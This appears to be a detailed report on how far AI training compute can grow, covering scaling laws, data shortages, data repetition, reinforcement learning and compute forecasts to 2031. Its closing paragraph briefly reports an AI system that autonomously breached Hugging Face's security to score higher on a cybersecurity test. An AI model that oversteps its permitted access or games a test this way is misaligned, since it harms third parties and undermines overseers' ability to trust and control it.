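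The most likely arrangement for 38 GW is therefore a dozen or more campuses of a few gigawatts each, connected by dedicated fiber. No single local grid would have to supply all the power, but the developer would still need 38 GW in total and the chips to use it.

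## Experiments on data limits and on the return from larger runs

A developer with 38 GW of power and the chips to use it would still need enough training data and a reason to expect a much better model. Researchers study both issues with scaling-law experiments, in which they train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of data, fit a curve to the models' prediction errors, and extend the curve to sizes nobody has trained.

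### The Chinchilla experiment

In the best-known of these experiments, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, each on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). They measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicts text.

In part of the experiment, models of different sizes were trained with the same number of FLOP. A model that is too small can't represent all the patterns in the text, while one that is too large uses up the FLOP before it has trained on enough data. The best size lies in between, and as compute increased, it grew at about the same rate as the best number of tokens. With a thousand times more compute, a developer should therefore use about 32 times as many parameters and 32 times as many tokens, since 32 × 32 is roughly 1,000.

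The team tested this rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb.

The team also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

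L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly.

| Constant | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
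| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues corrected the formula's constants by recovering 240 of the results from the colored dots in a published chart and fitting the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the DeepMind team's own experiments. They were wrong because the team's fitting software had stopped too early, as the team later confirmed. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, but for runs of 1e26 FLOP or more, the data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40.

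### What a thousandfold increase does to the loss

If compute grows a thousandfold and the developer splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows 31.6-fold. With the corrected constants, the size term shrinks by a factor of 31.6^0.348, or about 3.3, and the data term by 31.6^0.366, or about 3.5. E stays the same. The next table applies this to two of the baselines, assuming 20 tokens per parameter and models that use all their parameters for every token.

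| Training compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1e25 (GPT-4) | 0.044 | 0.039 | 1.900 |
| 2.1e28 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 1.841 |
| 1.3e27 (largest 2026 models) | 0.021 | 0.018 | 1.857 |
| 1.3e30 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 1.829 |

Each thousandfold increase in compute removes about 70% of the loss above the floor, so the gains keep getting smaller. Going from 2.1e22 FLOP to GPT-4's compute lowers the predicted loss by 0.20. The next thousandfold increase lowers it by 0.06, and a thousandfold increase from the 2026 baseline lowers it by 0.03.

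These small numbers don't necessarily mean small gains in ability. Loss is an average over all text, most of which is fairly easy to predict, so a model can improve a lot on rare and difficult text without changing the average much. The formula can't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

Applying the formula to a run of 2e28 FLOP is also a very long extrapolation. The largest of the fixed-budget experiments used 3e21 FLOP, about a seven-millionth as much, and Chinchilla confirmed the advice drawn from them at only about 190 times that size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions became less accurate as the gap between the small and large runs widened. The floor has a standard error of 0.03, nearly as large as the 0.04 of removable loss that the formula leaves for a 2026 model. It is fairly safe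 to assume that larger runs will keep lowering the loss, but how much further it can fall is unknown.

### Why large runs need more data than the rule suggests

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2e28 FLOP would need about 260 trillion tokens, though developers would probably want several times more.

Part of the reason is the cost of inference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, not the model that is cheapest to run. The best ratio may also depend on the data and the scale. For Llama 3.1, Meta found that a ratio of about 40 was best at around 4e25 FLOP.

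Sparse models raise the ratio much further. In a sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, many of the parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. At 8× sparsity, it uses about an eighth of the experts. Each token therefore takes less compute to process, so the same budget covers more tokens.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained mixture-of-experts models at Apple with between 0% and 98% of the experts inactive. They used budgets from 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP and parts of a 1.2-trillion-token dataset. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the best ones had more total parameters but fewer active ones. According to an outside reading of their charts, the best number of tokens per active parameter is about three times that of an ordinary model at 8× sparsity, and about six times at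 30×. The compute savings are also about threefold and sixfold, so going from 8× to 30× is worth roughly a doubling of compute.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern in new runs at five budgets. The exact multiples are less certain. Abnar and colleagues fitted their formula without their sparsest models, and it explained 68% of the variation in those models' results, compared with 99% for the models in the fit. They also ignored memory and communication overhead, which may rise with sparsity. Their sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than ordinary models with the same loss.

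### A worked example for 2028

The outside estimate of 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest 2026 models comes with a projection of 2e28 FLOP for 2028, about a thousand times GPT-4's compute. The projection assumes 30× sparsity and 240 tokens per active parameter, which is six times the 40 that Meta found for Llama 3.1. Since compute is 6 × active parameters × tokens, the best model would have

active parameters = √(2e28 ÷ (6 × 240)) ≈ 3.7 trillion

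tokens = 240 × 3.7 trillion ≈ 900 trillion

The projection assumes a developer has only 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. No developer has confirmed this figure. It is about five times the size of the largest disclosed datasets, such as those for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (36 trillion tokens) and Meta's Llama 4 Scout (40 trillion). But it is half the low end of Epoch AI's 2024 range for 2030, which was 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion. The 2028 model would need 4.5 times as much data as the developer has. The projection's 2026 models already use 160 trillion tokens, so the shortage would begin with the next generation.

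### How well repetition works

A developer can train on the same data several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) with more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, trained on up to 900 billion tokens. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

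Their formula for the value of repeated data is

effective tokens = unique tokens × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−repeats ÷ 15)))

where the first pass doesn't count as a repeat. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique data and five passes 4.5 times, so little is lost up to that point. Sixteen passes are worth only 10.5 times, and even endless repetition can't be worth more than 16 times.

More recent experiments suggest that repeating data can also do harm, because the model starts to memorize it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes over the data. Each extra pass did more damage than the one before, and the damage was greater in larger models. To compare their formula with earlier ones, they used each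 to choose a model for 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, then trained it. The table gives each model's perplexity, another way of expressing loss.

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

When data is scarce, a developer should put some of the extra compute into a larger model. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, a smaller model with more passes over the data. According to Lovelace and colleagues, Muennighoff's group reached that recommendation because it borrowed constants from the Chinchilla experiments, and refitting the constants to the group's own runs removes the disagreement. Lovelace and colleagues also reduced the damage from repeating data by about 70% with stronger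 weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training.

### How far repetition and larger models cover the shortage

The 2028 projection makes up the 4.5-fold data shortfall equally with a larger model and repeated data. Each contributes a factor of about 2.1, the square root of 4.5, so the model has 2.1 times as many active parameters, or 7.9 trillion, and makes 2.1 passes over the 200 trillion tokens. The run still uses 2e28 FLOP. At 30× sparsity, the model would have about 240 trillion parameters in total.

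The next table does the same for the other two targets. The last column shows the estimated effect of the data shortage, calculated with the corrected Chinchilla exponents and the repetition formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. A value of 80% means the run would reach the same loss as a run with 80% of the compute and unlimited fresh data.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Fresh tokens wanted | Passes over 200 trillion | Active parameters | Equivalent compute |
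|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e28 | 900 trillion | 2.1 | 7.9 trillion | 80% |
| 5e29 | 4,500 trillion | 4.7 | 88 trillion | 38% |
| 1.3e30 | 7,200 trillion | 6.0 | 180 trillion | 27% |

If repeating data did no harm beyond each repeat being worth less, the developer would do better to keep the smaller model and only repeat the data. The equivalent compute would then be about 92%, 54% and 37%. By either method, a shortage of data hardly matters for a run a thousand times larger than GPT-4's. A run a thousand times larger than Grok 4's would gain about as much as one 400 to 500 times larger with enough data, and for the 2026 baseline the equivalent is roughly 300 to 400 times.

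These percentages are rough, because the exponents come from small models without sparsity. The effect of memorization is especially hard to judge. In the comparison above, Lovelace and colleagues used models with more parameters than unique tokens. The 2028 model would have only 0.04 active parameters per unique token, but 1.2 counting all its parameters, and nobody has shown which ratio matters. Lovelace and colleagues also caution that they can't confirm their exponents for the largest models.

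Repeating data might also work less well on very large datasets than on the small ones in these experiments. A dataset of trillions of tokens already contains thousands of accounts of the same well-known events, so a model may learn most of what is in those accounts on its first pass.

### Where more data could come from

The assumed supply of unique data matters more than the details of repetition. With a quadrillion unique tokens instead of 200 trillion, the 5e29 run would have the same 4.5-fold data shortfall as the 2028 model and would lose only about a fifth of its value. Developers have several ways to reach that many tokens, though the public evidence for each is limited.

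Images, audio and video could supply far more tokens than text, but it isn't clear how much they help a model with language and reasoning. Video is also much harder to predict than text, because the next frame can differ in so many ways. There is better evidence that code helps. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training data could be as useful as doubling the amount of text, even for tests that involved only ordinary language.

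Developers also have data that outsiders cannot count, such as user conversations and the programs people write with AI tools. This data is valuable because it covers the work customers want done, but privacy rules and contracts limit its use.

The most flexible source is synthetic data, which a model writes for training other models. If a developer trains on this text without checking it, errors build up and variety shrinks. In mathematics and programming, software can test the answers and discard the wrong ones, so the remaining text can be better than what the model usually produces. Writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so if a model of the same size wrote all the data, total compute would rise by about a third, and by more if the developer discarded most of the output.

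Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, calculates that when data takes more money or compute to obtain, developers should use a smaller dataset and repeat it more often. The usual scaling laws assume that new data is as good as the old. Developers use their best sources first, so the next few hundred trillion tokens will probably be less useful than the formulas imply, unless careful filtering or synthetic data makes up for it.

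### How performance rises with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't need new text the way pretraining does, because the model generates its own attempts. If it kept improving models as compute grew, it could use FLOP that pretraining can't use well. It used little compute at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The paper adds that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

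Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public study of the returns, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the share of 1,000 other problems that each model solved. The results follow an S-shaped curve:

gain = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R₀ is the share the model solved at the start, A is the ceiling and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

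The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. Even if the GPUs had run at full BF16 speed, the whole run would have used only 9e23 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of Grok 4's compute.

The ceiling limits the gain from using a thousand times more compute on the same model. If B is 1, for example, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the possible gain, so any further compute can add only the last 9%. But developers can raise the ceiling. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61% of the problems. Larger models also have higher ceilings. The current version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that, in the same study, a sparse model with 17 billion active parameters needed only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning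 compute to match the 8-billion-parameter model.

Work from 2026 makes long extrapolations look less reliable. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) relates the gains from reinforcement learning to the size of the pretrained model, but its runs were too short to show where those gains level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that fitted curves predicted performance later in training more accurately for some training data and kinds of task than for others.

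### New abilities or existing ones

The limits of reinforcement learning also depend on whether it teaches a model anything new. Researchers test this by giving the base model, which is the model before this training, many attempts at each problem. If the base model eventually solves every problem that the trained model solves, training has mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

Several experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can bring out abilities the base model already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which the trained model usually does better when each model gets one attempt, but base models catch up when they get many. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to solve 29 school mathematics problems that it had first got wrong, but the base model solved all 29 within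 64 attempts. It may take very little to bring such abilities out. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's answer brought it close to the trained version's performance.

Other results are harder to explain this way. In the 29-problem test, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% over 2,000 more training steps after progress had apparently stopped. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can practice simple steps it already manages and then combine them into solutions the base model never produced.

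Cheng and colleagues found both effects in models with 12 and 14 billion parameters. In mathematics, training usually raised the success rate with one attempt but lowered it with 1,024 attempts, because the trained model used fewer ways of solving each problem. On a planning task that the 14-billion-parameter model rarely solved, training raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Across six benchmarks, about 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the base model's attempts at the same question. But the base model made only 16 attempts at each question, so it may use some of these methods too, but rarely.

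The evidence therefore favors a mixture, with existing abilities accounting for most of the gain when small models are trained briefly. Making an ability reliable is still valuable, since a user can't usually check a thousand answers to find the right one. But the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that common reinforcement learning methods can't make progress on a problem if the base model never answers it correctly. Larger pretrained models should solve more problems at least occasionally, so pretraining and reinforcement learning support each other.

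### Could reinforcement learning absorb the extra compute?

Suppose a developer pretrained the 2028 model with 2e28 FLOP and spent another 4.8e29 on reinforcement learning, for a total of a thousand times Grok 4's compute. Generating a token and then training on it takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter, so the budget would cover

4.8e29 ÷ (8 × 7.9 trillion) ≈ 7.6 quadrillion tokens

If an attempt took 100,000 tokens on average, the model could make 76 billion attempts. At a thousand attempts per task, the developer would need 76 million different tasks, each with a dependable way to score the result. Khatri and colleagues used a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Longer tasks, such as building a whole program, would reduce the number needed, because a single attempt can take millions of tokens.

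Reinforcement learning could therefore use almost any amount of compute, but no public experiment shows that using 24 times as much for it as for pretraining would be worthwhile. The experiments suggest that the gains would level off unless the developer also kept enlarging the model and adding tasks. There is better evidence for using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That would double the size of a run whose pretraining was short of data, which equals about five months of growth at a rate of fivefold a year.

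## Forecasts of training compute to 2031 and beyond

Limits on power, chips, money and data allow much larger training runs, but predicting when those runs will happen also requires guessing what companies will choose to build and how much of it they will use for one model. In 2024 and 2025, several forecasters published predictions with specific dates, and late 2026 is the first good opportunity to check them.

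### Five forecasts and how they have done

*IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, extrapolates a trend of training compute growing by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year. The largest cluster would grow tenfold every two years, starting from GPT-4's in 2022. By 2030 it would cost more than $1 trillion and use over a fifth of US electricity production.

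*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) calculates the compute used in training runs for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research by 2027. It multiplies the world's stock of AI chips by the leading company's share and by the fraction that company uses for training. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) extrapolates the speed and cost of the largest training systems. Epoch AI's report on 2030 extrapolates the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute.

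A newer projection to 2031 starts from the outside estimate of 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest 2026 models. It shares much of its method with Nesov's essay, so the two aren't independent.

| Forecast | For 2026 | For 2027–2028 | For 2030–2031 | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Cluster of 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW | 10 million, 10 GW (2028) | 100 million, 100 GW (2030) | Largest site has 1.48 million, but GPT-6 Astra used 0.25 million |
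| Dean, April 2025 | 4e27 FLOP by February | 2e28 by March 2027, 4e28 by December 2027 | None | Largest models at about 1.3e27 |
| Nesov, 2025 | System able to perform 4e27 FLOP | 5e28 (2028) | $770 billion system, considered unlikely (2030) | Abilene can perform about 3.7e27 |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | None | None | 1e29 FLOP (2030) | Growth of about threefold a year would now be enough |
| Outside projection, 2026 | 1.3e27 FLOP | 6e27 (2027), 2e28 (2028) | 1e29 (2030), 2.2e29 (2031) | Too recent to score |

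Aschenbrenner was most accurate about the industry as a whole. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026, and the industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. He expected AI to use 5% of American electricity, and the estimate of 21 to 28 GW for American AI datacenters is 4% to 6% of average production. His forecast of tens of millions of H100-equivalents shipped in 2026 also looks right, since sales would reach 33 million if their recent trend continued.

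His forecasts for the largest cluster are harder to judge. Colossus 2 is bigger than he forecast for 2026, but SpaceXAI shares it with other companies, and the largest cluster known to have been used for one model was about a quarter of the forecast size. His next forecast, 10 million H100-equivalents, looks too high for a single site. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site planned for early 2028, should have 4.5 million. He also assumed that each H100-equivalent would always need 1 kilowatt. The chips planned for Shackelford need about half that, so his 2030 cluster would draw closer to 50 GW than 100 GW.

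Dean's forecasts of chip supply have been good but slightly low. He expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later. Epoch AI estimates 20 million for 2025, and the sales trend leads to 53 million by the end of 2026. He also expected the leading company to use about 14% of the world's chips from April 2026, which matches the rough figure for OpenAI. His forecast of $45 billion in revenue for the leading company in 2026 was too low. Anthropic's revenue was $33.4 billion in the first three quarters and will pass $50 billion for the year if its fourth quarter is no worse than its third.

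Yet the training runs Dean forecast are about three times too large. The error seems to come from how he divided the company's chips. He gave 40% to training runs and only about 5% to research experiments until 2027. OpenAI, however, spent most of its 2024 research computing on experiments and later used only about 7% of its chips to train Astra. Dean warned that his estimates of how companies use their chips were a best guess, much less certain than his estimates of supply.

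Nesov predicted that Abilene would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, enough for about 4e27 FLOP. The site now has 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or about 410,000 Blackwell chips. Running all of them for three and a half months in BF16, as he assumed, would give 3.7e27 FLOP. But OpenAI used only part of the site for Astra.

Epoch AI's forecast has no figure for 2026, so it can be checked only against the growth still required to meet it. Training compute would have to grow 3.0-fold a year, well below the trend, to rise from the 1.6e27 FLOP of a three-month Astra run to 1e29 FLOP by mid-2030. Epoch AI also expected the world's installed AI computing capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, and it grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

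### Where the comparisons are unsafe

Numerical precision alone can change the order of the forecasts. Dean and Nesov counted in 16-bit arithmetic, while the newer outside projection assumes FP8, which gives twice as many FLOP on the same chips. Counted in FP8, Nesov's system for 2028 could perform 1e29 FLOP, compared with the outside projection of 2e28 FLOP for a model of that year. The gap between them is therefore fivefold, rather than 2.5-fold as in the table.

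The forecasts also measure different things. Aschenbrenner and Nesov described what a cluster could do if a developer used all of it. Dean's figure of 2e28 FLOP covers pretraining and later training on 36% of a company's chips for almost a year. The outside projection counts only three months of pretraining. A company could therefore match Dean's total without using that much compute in any single pretraining run.

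The choice of start date causes smaller errors. Aschenbrenner counted from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, rather than from its release seven months later. At fivefold growth a year, compute grows by a factor of 2.6 in seven months. Estimates also depend on the length of the training run. Epoch AI cited reports that training runs for leading models had settled at around two months. If Astra was trained for that long, it used 1.1e27 FLOP.

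Epoch AI's report also claims that the largest models of 2030 will use a thousand times the compute of "today's largest models". However, 1e29 FLOP is only 200 times the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI had released two months before the report. A thousandfold increase to 1e29 FLOP would have to start from 1e26. The short version, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, compares the same run with GPT-4 instead and gives "thousands of times", which is correct because the ratio is about 4,800.

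### One projection, year by year

The outside projection to 2031 is the most detailed of the five. For each year, it starts with the computing capacity a leading company would have at the end of the previous year and assumes the company could use part of it to pretrain one model. It also assumes that every run lasts three months and uses FP8 at 40% utilization.

| Model of | Company's capacity a year earlier | Used for pretraining | Chips | Pretraining compute |
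|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1–2 GW | 0.3 GW | H100 or Trainium 2 | 1.3e27 |
| 2027 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | Blackwell or Trainium 2 | 6e27 |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | Blackwell | 2e28 |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | Rubin | 8e28 |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | Rubin | 1e29 |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | Feynman, first version | 2.2e29 |

All the power figures are IT power. For 2029, the projection assumes about 580,000 Rubin processors per gigawatt, each with a peak speed of 8.75e15 FLOP per second in FP8:

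5 GW × 580,000 × 8.75e15 × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 8e28 FLOP

That comes to about 2.6 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power, or 2.1 million per gigawatt of facility power, the same ratio as in the April projection for Shackelford.

Training compute grows unevenly because developers change chips only in some years. The projection assumes that they need the newest racks, which have the most fast memory, to run their largest models for users, so they pretrain on chips about a generation older. Moving from Blackwell to Rubin makes the 2029 run four times as large as the one before. The 2030 run uses Rubin again, so the increase is much smaller. Over the five years from 2026, growth averages 2.8-fold a year.

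The 2031 run would use about 11,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, 440 times as much as Grok 4 and 170 times as much as the largest 2026 models. On this path, training runs would reach a thousand times GPT-4's compute in 2028, but would not reach a thousand times that of Grok 4 or the largest 2026 models by 2031.

The projection covers only pretraining, so reinforcement learning would add to these totals. If it added a fifth to a third, as in the outside calculation for Grok 4, the 2031 total would rise to between 2.6e29 and 2.9e29, still less than 600 times Grok 4's compute.

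The capacity figures up to 2028 fit Anthropic's contracts and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027, which according to Epoch AI is in the low double digits of gigawatts. The later figures have much less support. They rest on an estimate of how fast the world's AI computing will grow, and 40 GW at the end of 2030 is a third more than OpenAI's target for that year. Producing enough chips seems feasible. Epoch AI's 2024 study of physical limits estimated that chip production could support a largest run of 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP in 2030.

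The assumed share of capacity given to one run is more doubtful. Astra's chips equaled 14% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, close to the projection's assumption for 2026, but the projection assumes 25% to 33% from 2027 on. If the share stayed at 15%, the 2031 run would use about 1.2e29 FLOP, or 240 times Grok 4's compute.

Data would also be scarcer than in the 2028 example. The 2031 model would ideally train on 3,000 trillion tokens, 15 times the assumed supply of unique data. The projection compensates with nearly four passes over the data and a model with 48 trillion active parameters.

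### Why growth could slow after 2028

Most of the growth in training systems has come from higher spending. Nesov compared the clusters of about 100,000 H100s that developers built in 2024, at $4 billion to $5 billion each, with Abilene, which he expected to cost $22 billion to $28 billion. Cost rose about 2.35-fold a year, while price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year. Spending therefore accounted for about 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

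At that rate, the largest system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the first amount borderline plausible and the second impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. The 2030 figure is 1.7 times the total that Anthropic has contracted to pay for purchases and leases by the end of that year.

Once spending stops rising, only better chips are left. Nesov calculated that training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that increase from price-performance alone would take

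ln(2,000) ÷ ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years

so the next 2,000-fold increase would finish around 2050. With Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49-fold a year for price-performance, it would take 19 years.

A commenter in the online discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gives a slightly later date for the same slowdown. The commenter expects that between 2029 and 2031 developers will train models with 100 to 400 times the compute of the best deployed ones, and that funding for training systems will stop growing at about that time.

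The largest sites already appear to be falling behind the spending trend. Epoch AI's estimate for the Milam County site implies a cost of $13,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, Fairwater Wisconsin would cost about $58 billion, less than half of the $140 billion on trend for 2028. A comment under Nesov's essay predicted this in 2025, giving 2 GW as more likely than 5 GW for the largest 2028 site. Epoch AI now expects Fairwater to have 2.26 GW of IT power. Developers could still put more money into one training run by combining sites.

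### Replies to the slowdown argument

Several people who discussed Nesov's essay thought he had overstated the slowdown, and he accepted some of their points.

Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make, so if competition forced prices down, developers would get more computing for the same money. One commenter estimated that this could cut the cost of a datacenter by 30% to 60%. Even a 60% cut would shorten the 22 years by less than three, because prices can fall this way only once. Google already avoids much of Nvidia's margin by using its own chips. A price drop before 2028 would speed up growth in the 2020s and make the slowdown afterwards sharper.

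Another reply started from chip production instead of money. Training compute depends on how much computing fits on each square millimeter of silicon, how much silicon manufacturers produce for AI, and what share of it one run gets. For the three years after the essay, the commenter estimated growth of

1.35 (efficiency) × 1.65 (production) × 1.5 (share) ≈ 3.3-fold a year

The share can't grow forever, and production will slow once AI chips have taken over the spare capacity in existing factories. But neither efficiency nor production has to stop growing. The commenter guessed that in the long run efficiency would grow 1.2-fold a year and production 1.3-fold, or about 1.55-fold together. Dean similarly forecast that production growth would slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, as manufacturers run short of advanced silicon capacity.

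Spending probably won't stay flat either. The largest investment projects of the internet boom around 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year. If the biggest AI companies grow in a similar way, one of them might build an $840 billion training system in 2050. Spending would then grow about 1.1-fold a year. With price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year, training compute would again grow about 1.55-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045 instead of 2050.

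These two calculations agree closely, but both are rough guesses about decades of technology and business. Another commenter pointed out that chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so if spending on chips stopped growing, their research budgets would too, and price-performance might improve by less than 1.4-fold a year.

The next table shows how much the forecast depends on the growth rate after 2028, assuming that the largest run uses 2e28 FLOP in mid-2028, as in the outside projection.

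| Growth a year after mid-2028 | What it represents | 1,000 × Grok 4 (5e29) | 1,000 × largest 2026 models (1.3e30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | Price-performance alone | Early 2038 | Late 2040 |
| 1.55× | Slow growth in spending or chip output | Late 2035 | Start of 2038 |
| 2.2× | The outside projection's rate from 2028 to 2031 | Mid-2032 | Late 2033 |
| 5× | The trend since 2020 | Mid-2030 | Early 2031 |

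### Whether revenue can keep spending growing

The slowdown argument assumes that AI will not become a transformative commercial success, an assumption that looks less secure than it did in early 2025. One commenter on the essay used today's technology giants to gauge what AI might earn. A product that is mildly useful to everyone in the world brings in roughly $100 billion a year. If AI became much better, the relevant comparison would be some part of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars.

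Anthropic's annualized revenue is now $68 billion, already within a factor of two of the lower figure. The higher figure is still unknown. Epoch AI argues that if AI developers' revenue kept growing at its 2025 pace, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which would justify training clusters costing over $100 billion.

A $770 billion system is much harder to justify. Spread over five years, it would cost $154 billion a year before electricity, more than twice Anthropic's current revenue. To recover that cost, a company would have to share the system between training and serving customers, and its revenue would need to reach several hundred billion dollars a year. That is conceivable after a year in which Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, but that growth has begun to slow.

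Growth will most likely slow later and less sharply than Nesov forecasts. Existing contracts support growth into 2028, and the rate would fall to 1.4-fold only if spending stopped growing. Nesov still seems right that fivefold growth can't last into the 2030s without revenue on a scale that no company has yet reached.

### Larger projects take longer

A 2025 essay from Epoch AI gives a separate reason to expect a slowdown. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in computing would earn, so rather than pay for it all at once, they are more likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting models to reach customers, and then decide whether to continue. Each round takes longer than the last because bigger investments require slower kinds of construction.

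| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a datacenter | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large datacenter or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

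Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in investment adds about a year of delay. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing at the time, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the growing delays move the date to around 2035. The size of the effect is uncertain, as the essay elsewhere gives eight months per tenfold increase and says four months is plausible.

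Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion in about ten years means growing roughly 1.5-fold a year. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, OpenAI's computing capacity would still grow about 2.3-fold a year. This is a much gentler slowdown than Nesov's and close to the rate in the outside projection after 2028. Epoch AI adds that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers used a larger share of their chips for them.

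The estimated construction times have been fairly accurate. The three sites that have reached 1 GW took between 1.3 and 2.4 years, near the lower end of Epoch AI's range for very large datacenters. However, investors financed a gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic before it had the revenue to pay for it, which is earlier than the argument assumes. Spending on computing at both Anthropic and OpenAI has also grown faster than the essay's rate of 2.2-fold a year.

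Still, Anthropic's deals reflect some of the caution Epoch AI described, because staged loans and conditional commitments let the companies change course before the largest projects begin. New chip factories are a more definite limit because they take 4 to 5 years. A training run that needs chips from a factory nobody has started to build would therefore happen in 2031 or later.

### The deliberate pauses of 2026

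Developers can also choose to slow down, and in 2026 two did so for safety reasons. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The breach was part of an autonomous attempt by AI to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

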